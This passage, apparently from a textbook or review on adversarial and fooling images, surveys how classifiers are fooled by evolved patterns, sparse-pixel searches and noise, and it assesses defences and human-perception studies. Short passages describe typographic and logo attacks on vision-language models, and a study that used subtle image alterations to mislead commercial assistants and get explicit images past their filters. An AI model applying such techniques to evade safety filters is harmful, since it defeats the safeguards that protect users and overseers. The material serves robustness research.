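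The linear formula shows why changing a small area can be enough to alter the answer. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image and contains 7,500 colour values. If the values start at mid-grey, each can move by 0.5. With an average weight size of 0.01, the score can change by $7{,}500 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 37.5$, over three times the effect of the invisible change to the whole image.

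Vision-language models have a further weakness because they learn from web pictures whose captions often repeat the words shown in the picture. Writing the name of a wrong class on a picture, known as a typographic attack, can be enough to change the answer. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found that logos can also work, as can text that doesn't match the class name. They searched a large collection of web images for logos and text, pasted each candidate onto pictures of other classes and counted how often the model switched to the target class. They then looked for the best position, which was usually the top middle of the picture.

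Some of the successful items are easy to understand. The misspelling "senors" pushed models towards describing a person as a senior, and red-and-white designs pushed them towards "Japan". Misleading backgrounds cause ordinary errors in a similar way, such as snow for shovels, but here somebody deliberately finds and uses the association. The search requires only the model's answers, not its gradients.

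Attacks combining text and graphics succeeded up to 100% of the time, and items found with one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another. Blocking class names isn't enough, because the attacker may use a logo or word that nobody anticipated. Qraitem and colleagues tried adding a description of the pasted item to the prompt, which lowered success rates by at most 15%.

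## Why are meaningless images named with confidence?

In the shark figure, the synthetic pattern got a much higher confidence than the real hammerhead. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that such patterns are easy to make for most ImageNet classes. They had hoped that images evolved to score highly would come to look like the objects, rather than fool the network.

### Breeding images for a high score

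Their evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, works on all the classes at once. It stores the best image found so far for each class and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored image at random and alter it at random.
2. Run the classifier on the altered image and read the softmax value for every class.
3. Wherever the new image beats a class's stored image, put it in that image's place.

The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so a black-box attacker could run it. The confidences below are softmax values for the search's target class.

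Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. The direct encoding lists one number for each pixel of a digit image, or three for each pixel of a colour image. The numbers start as random noise and mutate independently. The indirect encoding is a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Mutating this network alters the whole picture in a regular way. For example, a bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine wave applied to the vertical one makes it repeat from top to bottom. CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website PicBreeder, where people choose which images survive, users had bred CPPN pictures of objects, and AlexNet often gave these pictures related labels.

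On handwritten digits, the classifier's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations for both encodings. The direct encoding produced static, and the CPPNs produced abstract strokes. Images labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

AlexNet was harder to fool with individually mutated pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, although the search found images that scored above 99% for 45 classes. Patterned images from CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7%, so a threshold that rejected half of these images would also have rejected more than half of the correct answers.

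A third method, gradient ascent, requires access to the network's weights. It starts from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the chosen class's softmax value. This also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Blurring the image slightly at each step, or shrinking its pixel values towards the average, made the results more recognisable but lowered the confidence.

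### What the patterns contain

The patterns often include something typical of the class. The image for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A person who knows the label can sometimes see the connection, which complicates the definition of a fooling image. The search can succeed without adding the rest of the object, because a few features that separate the class from the other 999 are enough for a confident label.

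Many of the images repeat one element many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that AlexNet relies more on local features, such as a remote control's buttons, than on the object's overall structure, which would limit the number of buttons.

Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate. ImageNet contains many breeds, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that having more training pictures of these animals may have reduced overfitting. They also suggest that a pattern typical of one small, fluffy breed raises the logits of similar breeds. Softmax then divides the probability among them.

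Some of the features that the search exploits are common to different networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterned images, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. Chance agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1%. Averaging the outputs of three networks didn't prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

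### Random noise is often enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such an elaborate search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They used the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would assign to none of the known classes. To test classifiers, they drew every pixel value independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

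| Classifier | Data it was trained on | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

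Softmax makes the problem worse by forcing the probabilities to sum to 1, but using a separate output for each class doesn't remove it. Depth isn't the cause either, since the linear classifier also fails. However, the MNIST test is harsher than any ordinary picture a user could submit, because digit pixels run from 0 to 1 and about two thirds of the values drawn from this bell curve lie outside that range.

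Noise alone produces only some of the labels. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 network's errors on noise were "frog", and none were "airplane" or "truck". To get a particular label, Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step towards that class. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the geometric shapes in Nguyen and colleagues' pictures came from the encoding and weren't needed to fool a network.

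### A few dots on a black canvas

A much simpler search also works on ImageNet. The one in *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts with a black image and a target class. At each of 50,000 steps, the algorithm picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, gives that channel a random brightness, and keeps the change only if the target's softmax value rises.

They also repeated the 2014 experiments, with the original number of queries and with more. The table gives median confidences over the 1,000 classes, and its headings give the number of queries per class.

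| Network | Patterned images (2,000) | Patterned images (50,000) | Direct encoding (8,000) | Direct encoding (50,000) | SPOOF (50,000) | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

For ResNet-50, SPOOF changed only about 630 of the 50,176 pixels and left the fooling image almost empty, so a high score doesn't require a picture full of repeated buttons or stitching. The direct-encoding results also show that AlexNet's apparent resistance to pixel-by-pixel search in the 2014 experiment came mostly from stopping the search too early.

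Some classes resisted fooling, which the medians don't show. SPOOF's mean confidence was 75.42% for AlexNet and 79.53% for ResNet-50, well below the medians, but 99.41% for ViT-B/16. This vision transformer, designed in 2020, was the easiest network to fool in most of the tests. SPOOF needed only 13,700 queries per class to reach a median confidence of 95% on it. Starting from a white canvas also worked, after a short delay, while starting from random pixels worked least well.

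### Labels for regions with no data

Nguyen and colleagues explain this confidence mainly by the fact that these classifiers are discriminative models, which learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image. Such a model also assigns labels throughout open space, the region far from any training images. An open-set photograph falls in this region because the world contains more than the known classes, whereas a search for fooling images can look there for the images with the highest confidence.

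A classifier could in principle give every class an equal probability in open space, so open space alone doesn't explain high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that networks built from ReLU units nearly always give one class a high probability there instead.

As long as no ReLU switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The switches cut the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$, which traces a ray outwards from the all-black image. Since the regions are convex, the ray can't return to one it has left, and it must eventually stay in a single region for good. There, the logit of class $k$ is

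$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

with fixed weights $v_k$ and a fixed constant $a_k$. If $k$ is the class with the largest slope $v_k^\top x$, its softmax value is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)^\top x + a_l - a_k}}$$

Every slope difference in the exponents is negative, so the sum shrinks to 0 and the confidence tends to 1. This fails only on rays where two classes tie for the largest slope, which almost never happens unless their weights in the final region are identical.

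Suppose three classes have slopes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and constants of zero. At $\alpha = 1$ the confidence is 0.37, barely above one third. At $\alpha = 10$ it is 0.67, and at $\alpha = 100$ it is 0.99995. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but here the classifier still reaches the same confidences, only farther out along the ray.

RBF networks, by contrast, produce logits close to zero for any input far from all of their stored centres, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. This explains their perfect score on random noise.

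The ReLU theorem relies on inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values can't. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then cut all values back to the permitted range, which set about 88% of them to full brightness. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images, so it also has regions of high confidence among valid pictures.

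The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because it covers fully connected and convolutional networks but not the attention layers of a vision transformer, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was the easiest network for SPOOF to fool. The broader point about unconstrained regions applies to all of these networks, since ordinary training doesn't penalise them for being confident about a nearly black picture.

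### Retraining with fooling images

A developer can try to supply that penalty by adding fooling images to the training set as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 9,000 patterned images for ImageNet, and then ran the same search against the new network. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues tried the same remedy with 10,000 training images and got very different results:

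| Network | Search | Part of the network retrained | Median confidence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2014) | Patterned images | All of it | 88.1% | 11.7% |
| AlexNet (2025) | Patterned images | Last layer | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| ResNet-50 | Patterned images | Last layer | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patterned images | Last layer | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| AlexNet (2025) | Direct encoding | Last layer | 99.91% | 99.72% |
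| ResNet-50 | Direct encoding | Last layer | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct encoding | Last layer | 99.49% | 99.95% |

For AlexNet and patterned images, the two experiments used the same kind of search and a similar number of fooling images. The clearest difference is that Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network for 450,000 steps, or about 90 passes through the data, while Gupta and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which they trained for 10 passes.

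The last layer only computes weighted sums of existing features. If none of these features separates patterns from photographs, changing the weights won't help. Full training can develop new features, and there is evidence that it did. The 2014 network assigned 45 of 70 PicBreeder images to the extra class, although it had not been trained on CPPN images of that kind, so it had evidently learned to detect CPPN images in general. This also limits the success, because the PicBreeder images were recognisable pictures and the network was tested only against more CPPN images.

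The same reasoning may explain the exception in the table. ResNet-50's frozen features may already distinguish dense pixel noise from photographs, in which case a new last layer is enough. Nobody has retrained one network both ways and compared the results, so this explanation of the gap is an inference.

Training on fooling images doesn't always prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues trained 15 networks in succession on MNIST, each time adding images that had fooled the earlier networks to the training data. The last network's median confidence in images made to fool it was still 99.15%. They suspect that CPPN images are harder to tell from digits than from photographs, which seems plausible, since CPPN images and digits both consist of simple strokes.

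SPOOF also fooled all three retrained networks, with median confidences between 97% and almost 100%, so retraining didn't stop the attack. Those runs don't show how much retraining slowed it, because they had 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000.

### Training on the worst noise nearby

Adding examples of noise has a similar weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on random noise, but noise plus one gradient step still fooled it. Hein and colleagues responded by borrowing the idea of adversarial training. Their method minimises

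$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\ \log \max_k P(k \mid u)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $Z$ is a noise image, and the inner search finds the image $u$ near it that gets the highest confidence. Training then pushes that confidence down. The results on CIFAR-10, where confidence can't fall below 0.100, were:

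| Training | Error rate on CIFAR-10 | Average confidence on noise | Average confidence on noise altered by a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.87% | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| With noise | 8.87% | 0.100 | 0.985 |
| With the worst noise nearby | 8.44% | 0.100 | 0.112 |

The worst-case version solved the problem it was trained on without reducing accuracy, but the test images lay within 0.3 of the kind of noise used in training. A black canvas with a few coloured dots lies outside that range, as do many CPPN patterns, so the method may not work for them. It also didn't help with recognisable unknown objects. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.856 with ordinary training and 0.852 with the worst-case method.

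### Asking how likely the image is

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a more general remedy that uses a generative model to estimate $p(x)$, the probability density of an image under the training distribution. If that density is low, the system can ignore the classifier's confidence. They couldn't test this in 2014 because the generative models of the time didn't scale to ImageNet.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found a serious obstacle. They trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per colour value it needed to encode various images. Fewer bits mean that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

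| Images | Bits per colour value |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.589 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigned far higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. Two other types of generative model did the same. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to pixel statistics. The colour values of house numbers have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so house numbers lie where the model's density is high. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raised their likelihood.

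Judging by the table, a filter on $p(x)$ would catch fooling images made of static but could let SPOOF's nearly blank canvases through. If 1.25% of the pixels needed as many bits as noise and the rest as few as plain grey, the average would be about 0.8 bits, well below that of a real photograph. This estimate is rough because the canvases are black rather than grey, and isolated dots may need more bits than dots surrounded by noise.

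Rejecting images that are unusually likely, as well as those that are unlikely, does not always solve this problem. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this method and reports failures, including one with Glow trained on celebrity faces, where the likelihoods of CIFAR images overlapped so closely with those of new faces that no threshold could reliably separate them.

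Another approach is to learn a separate generative model for each class and choose the class whose model assigns the image the highest likelihood. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested such a classifier on fooling images. Starting from noise, they used gradient ascent to search for images that the models would classify with at least 90% confidence. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but the generative classifier did not.

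This success depended on a small constant that Schott and colleagues added to every class's score before dividing each score by their sum. Without the constant, an image with a likelihood of $10^{-40}$ under one class and $10^{-50}$ under another would be assigned to the first class with a probability of almost 1, although it fits neither. With a constant of $10^{-10}$, both classes would get one half. The same constant didn't help ordinary networks, because their scores for meaningless images aren't necessarily low. The search against this classifier may have been weaker because the classifier's structure prevents the exact computation of gradients, and a first attempt to classify CIFAR-10 images reached only 54% accuracy.

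Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, found a similar divide between digits and photographs. Their models easily detected random images. They also gave blends of two MNIST digits a much lower likelihood than real digits, but they gave blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than the originals and labelled them confidently. One reason is that the label has very little effect on the likelihood the models are trained to maximize. Describing a CIFAR-10 picture takes over 10,000 bits, and knowing its class can save at most 3.3 of them.

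Generative classifiers have since become much better at handling photographs, thanks to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to an image, have the model predict that noise once for each possible class, and choose the class with the smallest error. Their classifier kept 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against slight alterations of up to 8/255. But if $L(x,y)$ is the prediction error for class $y$, the class probabilities are

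$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-L(x,y)}}{\sum_k e^{-L(x,k)}}$$

This is softmax again, and $p(x)$ has cancelled out. Errors of 10, 13 and 15 give the best class a probability of 0.95. Errors of 1,010, 1,013 and 1,015 give it the same probability, even though the model is now predicting the noise badly for all three classes. A system could use the size of the errors as a separate estimate of $p(x)$, but it would have to avoid the problem that Nalisnick and colleagues found in older models.

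Diffusion classifiers may still resist some patterns. According to *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), those built on the image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion rely on shape far more than discriminative classifiers do, and Imagen comes close to people. A grid of buttons without the outline of a remote control might therefore get a lower score. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) certifies over 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures against any change with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.25, but a fooling image needn't be close to a real picture, so this guarantee may not cover it.

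## Where do the borders between the four kinds run?

An adversarial image lies very close to a real photograph, while a fooling image may be far from all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) maps kinds of failure roughly by their distance from the training images, but the map leaves out one of the four kinds and can't explain another.

### A map with two axes

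The training images sit at the origin of the map. The horizontal axis shows covariate shift. Adversarial images are closest to the origin because the changes to them are imperceptible. Style changes lie farther out, and domain changes farther still. The vertical axis shows semantic shift, with unknown classes close to the training classes near the bottom and more distant ones higher up. "Adversarial OOD", which means deliberately altered images of unknown classes, lies between the axes.

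On this map, the altered hammerhead would be just to the right of the origin, a pencil sketch of a hammerhead farther right, and the unlisted fish a short way up. The unaltered hammerhead that the classifier labels "great white shark" would be at the origin, along with all the hammerheads it labels correctly.

The map has no entry for fooling images. They belong to no class, so they have no position on the vertical axis. They might go far to the right, because coloured static looks nothing like a photograph, but that placement wouldn't distinguish static the network labels with 99% confidence from static it labels with 5%.

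Adversarial images are clearly a distribution shift, but calling them that explains little. Wang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the label of any given image the same. Altered hammerheads fit this definition, since ordinary photography practically never produces them and they still show hammerheads. Hammerheads with equally large random changes also fit, but the network usually labels those correctly. In the linear example from earlier, an attacker's changes moved the score hundreds of times farther than random ones of the same size. The difference comes from the direction of the change relative to the network's weights. The definition leaves out the network, yet an alteration that fools one network may leave another's answer unchanged.

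Knowing which kind of image a system faces doesn't settle how it should respond. Karunanayake and colleagues count a system as robust if it either classifies altered images correctly or detects them. Yang and colleagues list defence against adversarial images as a use of anomaly detection, which aims to flag inputs, but for most other covariate shifts the aim is to classify them.

### Cases between the definitions

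The three questions that separate the four kinds give less tidy answers for some images:

| Image | True class known? | Recognisable to a person? | Found by a search against a model? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A photograph | Yes | Yes | Selected, but not made | The correct label |
| Picture from an evolved text prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not by altering a picture | The correct label |
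| Random noise | No | No | No | Rejection |
| Altered photograph of the unlisted fish | No | Yes | Yes | Rejection |
| Handwritten 3 that somebody has turned into a 5 | Yes | Yes | No, made without using a model | The new label |

The unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A are ordinary misclassifications, although *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) follows the dataset's creators in calling them "natural adversarial examples". The photographs existed before anyone ran a classifier on them, and any user could have submitted one. Selecting them affects only how common the errors are in the test set. The third question should therefore ask whether a search made the image.

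Karunanayake and colleagues apply the same phrase to a fatal accident in Florida in May 2016, when the vision system of a Tesla on autopilot mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Nobody had altered the trailer or looked for a scene that would fool the car, so "adversarial" is misleading here too.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* also describes a case that is harder to place. Prompts with words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" can lead to pictures that classifiers get wrong. An evolutionary search starts with 20 prompts per animal and recombines and mutates them over eight generations, which yields 160 misleading pictures per class. These pictures resemble adversarial images in origin, because a search produced them, and ImageNet-A in appearance. But the search altered words rather than the pixels of an existing photograph. Adversarial images must be slight alterations,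 so these pictures don't qualify. That seems right, because there is no original picture to measure the change against.

Random noise differs from a fooling image only in that nobody searched for an image that would fool the classifier. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, generated two noise images and gave them to GoogLeNet, which labelled one "velvet" and the other "window screen". With OpenMax in place of softmax, the same network labelled both "unknown". Noise calls for the same response as a fooling image, but a developer can estimate how often a given kind of noise causes errors by generating more of it.

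An altered photograph of the unlisted fish is neither an adversarial image in the narrow sense, since its class is not on the list, nor a fooling image, since anyone can see a fish. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would reject the original photograph, but an attacker can get it accepted by raising the confidence above 0.5, without changing the label, which was already wrong. To do this, the attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classification loss. An attacker can also alter a photograph of a real hammerhead so that the detector rejects it, and the system then fails on a known class without returning a wrong label.

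### Changes that people see and the network misses

Adversarial images show that a network is too sensitive to changes that don't matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied the opposite fault, where a network is not sensitive enough to changes that matter.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible ImageNet classifier, whose outputs contain enough information to reconstruct the image exactly. It uses only 1,000 of these outputs, the logits, to classify the image. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the image that supplied the remaining outputs. If the logits came from a photograph of a hammerhead and the other outputs from a photograph of a teapot, the result would look like the teapot, but the network would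 give it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the hammerhead. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%, so it wasn't an unusually poor classifier. A gradient search produced the same effect in ResNet-152, a standard network, though the logits matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards logits that predict the label but doesn't discourage the network from leaving other information about the class in the numbers it ignores. To fix this, they train a second classifier on the ignored numbers and train the main network to make that classifier fail. They prove that the logits then retain all the information about the class, even under what they call an "adversarial distribution shift". The proof assumes, among other things, that the shift doesn't make the ignored numbers more informative about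 the class. The idea of a shift is useful here because its definition limits what the attacker can change.

Too little sensitivity doesn't necessarily create a fifth kind of image. Let $f$ be the classifier's label and $h$ the label a person would give. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one image $z$ can satisfy both of these descriptions, with different starting images $a$ and $b$:

$$h(z) = h(a) \quad\text{but}\quad f(z) \ne f(a)$$

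$$h(z) \ne h(b) \quad\text{but}\quad f(z) = f(b)$$

Suppose $z$ shows a great white shark and the classifier labels it "hammerhead". This single error can be described in two ways, depending on which image we compare $z$ with. Between a correctly labelled great white and $z$, the label changed although the species didn't, while between a correctly labelled hammerhead and $z$, the label stayed the same although the species changed.

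This equivalence depends on allowing changes of any size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, limit the change to $\varepsilon$ and find a conflict between ignoring harmless changes and detecting changes of class. Suppose the nearest picture of another class is 3 units from a photograph, while a harmless shift of the whole picture is 5 units away. A network that ignores all changes up to 3 units may still misclassify the shifted picture, but one that ignores all changes up to 5 units will miss the change of class.

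Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program looked for the most similar training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and copied over as few of the differences as it could. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55% of digits when it could change pixels by any amount but had to change few of them (about 26 of the 784 on average in the successful cases), and on 37% when it could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hand editing under the second limit succeeded on 88%.

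Networks with defences against adversarial images did worse on these digits than an ordinary one. On the successful changes to a few pixels, the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five defended networks. Another network was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it also covered changes that made people see a different digit, and the original answer was then wrong. On the 100 digits that the program had changed within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

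A network can learn to ignore such changes because the training set contains misleading shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image. This number is a fairly good sign of an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

The definition of an adversarial image assumes that a slight alteration doesn't change the true class, and these digits show that a numerical limit on the alteration can't guarantee this. A better measure of distance would have to place every picture closer to others of its class than to pictures of any other class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then classify each new picture by giving it the label of its nearest neighbour. For photographs, they cite a change of 16/255 that makes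 a cat look like a shower curtain print. The usual limits of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 are smaller, so most images altered within them probably keep their class.

### Does only the canvas differ?

Rozsa and colleagues see little difference between making a fooling image and making an adversarial one. They compare both to "painting to a non-blank canvas" whose background is either recognisable or not.

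To test attacks on different starting images, they used eight photographs, two of Nguyen and colleagues' patterns and two images of random noise. They tried to get each image classified under every other ImageNet label by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to bring the logits closer to a target. They then compared each result with its starting image, using a similarity score designed to match human perception, on which 1 means identical.

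| Starting image | Labels reached | Average similarity to the starting image |
|---|---|---|
| Eight photographs | 99.3–100% | 0.992–0.998 |
| Two patterned fooling images | 99.6–99.9% | 0.960–0.995 |
| Two images of random noise | 99.0–99.9% | 0.999 |

The same method evidently works on all three canvases, with changes that are mostly very hard to see. Common usage also supports the comparison. An adversarial example, in the broadest definition that Tramèr and colleagues discuss, is any input created to make the classifier's label differ from a person's. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argues that the term covers a series of model limitations, some of which may still be undiscovered.

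But the experiment doesn't show that the two failures have the same cause. GoogLeNet had given the patterns and the noise known labels ("coral reef" and "coil" for the patterns) before the attack began. Rozsa and colleagues showed that such a label is easy to change, but not why a meaningless picture gets a confident label. Their search also stopped as soon as the target label ranked first, however low its confidence, whereas a fooling image needs high confidence by definition.

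Results on defences also count against the canvas view. Schott and colleagues found that an adversarially trained digit classifier still gave high confidence to unrecognisable images. Such training teaches a network to keep the same answer for images close to real digits, but not to recognise when an image contains no digit. The canvas view therefore describes the attacker's method well but not the classifier's mistake. It also omits that the right response to an adversarial image differs from the right response to a fooling image.

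Tramèr and colleagues' definitions suggest that fooling images could be grouped with failures of too little sensitivity. They describe human judgement as a function that returns either a known class or, for pictures that people can't label, a "garbage class". They define a failure of too little sensitivity as a change that alters a person's answer but not the network's, provided that the person's new answer isn't "garbage". Without that condition, many fooling images would qualify, because the network still answers "shark" when everything that made the picture a shark is gone. The unlisted fish would also qualify, because a person asked to choose among the known classes would have to put it in the garbage class.

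### What people see in these images

All of these definitions depend on what people see, which researchers long assumed without testing it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In most of them, they told participants that a machine had given each image a surprising label and asked them to guess it.

In the original study, between 81% and 98% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average.

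| Images | Choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same | All 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 fooling images made of static | Which image fits the label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
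| 100 altered digits | The 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a small altered area | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 objects with a misleading texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random should match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. A random guesser has a 26.4% chance of two or more matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, so about 45% of random guessers would have counted as agreeing with the machine. The actual figures were well above that, at 88% and 90%, but none of the 335 people in these two experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

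Agreement also varied greatly between images. It was at or below chance for 21 of the 48, but one image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" did look like a chain-link fence, so the label is right and the picture isn't a fooling image.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with 200 people in each. In one, people chose among four labels for ten of the patterned images. They agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternative labels were random, but only 28.5% when the alternatives shared a visible feature with the image; chance was 25%. The distance from chance fell from 1.54 to 0.30 standard deviations. An orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" might equally suggest a table lamp or a missile. The network had been more than 99% confident in its labels even though it had all those alternatives available.

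Another experiment compared the fooling images that a separate group of 100 people had judged most and least like their labels. People agreed with the network far more often than chance on the best images (by 2.01 standard deviations) and less often than chance on the worst (by 0.99), though the network was equally confident about both. In a third experiment, people chose which of three new images, made by a gradient search that started from random noise, matched a label. They did no better than chance, and no single image scored significantly above it. When Dujmović and colleagues selected patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, people still agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance if the alternatives were plausible.

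Dujmović and colleagues chose some of the alternatives and images because they were hard, so the low scores don't represent fooling images in general. Zhou and Firestone's random alternatives made the task easier. Together, the experiments suggest that people often see a resemblance, but rarely one specific enough to single out the network's label. People always chose from a set of options, which makes a resemblance easier to see, and Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people would easily identify the labels without some idea of the options. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without anyone taking it for one. A classifier that must choose a label can't make this distinction. It is safest to call an image a fooling image only if people wouldn't take it for the object, though they may see a likeness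 once they know the label.

For adversarial images, the gap between people and networks is clearer. Zhou and Firestone used digits and photographs with visible alterations, and they doubt that people could decipher a change spread thinly over every pixel. In an experiment described by Dujmović and colleagues, people saw altered animal photographs for about 70 milliseconds, and the alterations reduced their accuracy by less than 10%. Current commercial models remain much more vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used public CLIP models to make subtle alterations that also misled systems such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get explicit images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

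### Unrecognisable images that match a photograph inside the network

The search for a fooling image usually aims at a high score. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead recorded the activations of one network layer (the numbers it produces) for a natural photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. If a layer's activations match, so do those of all later layers, including the logits.

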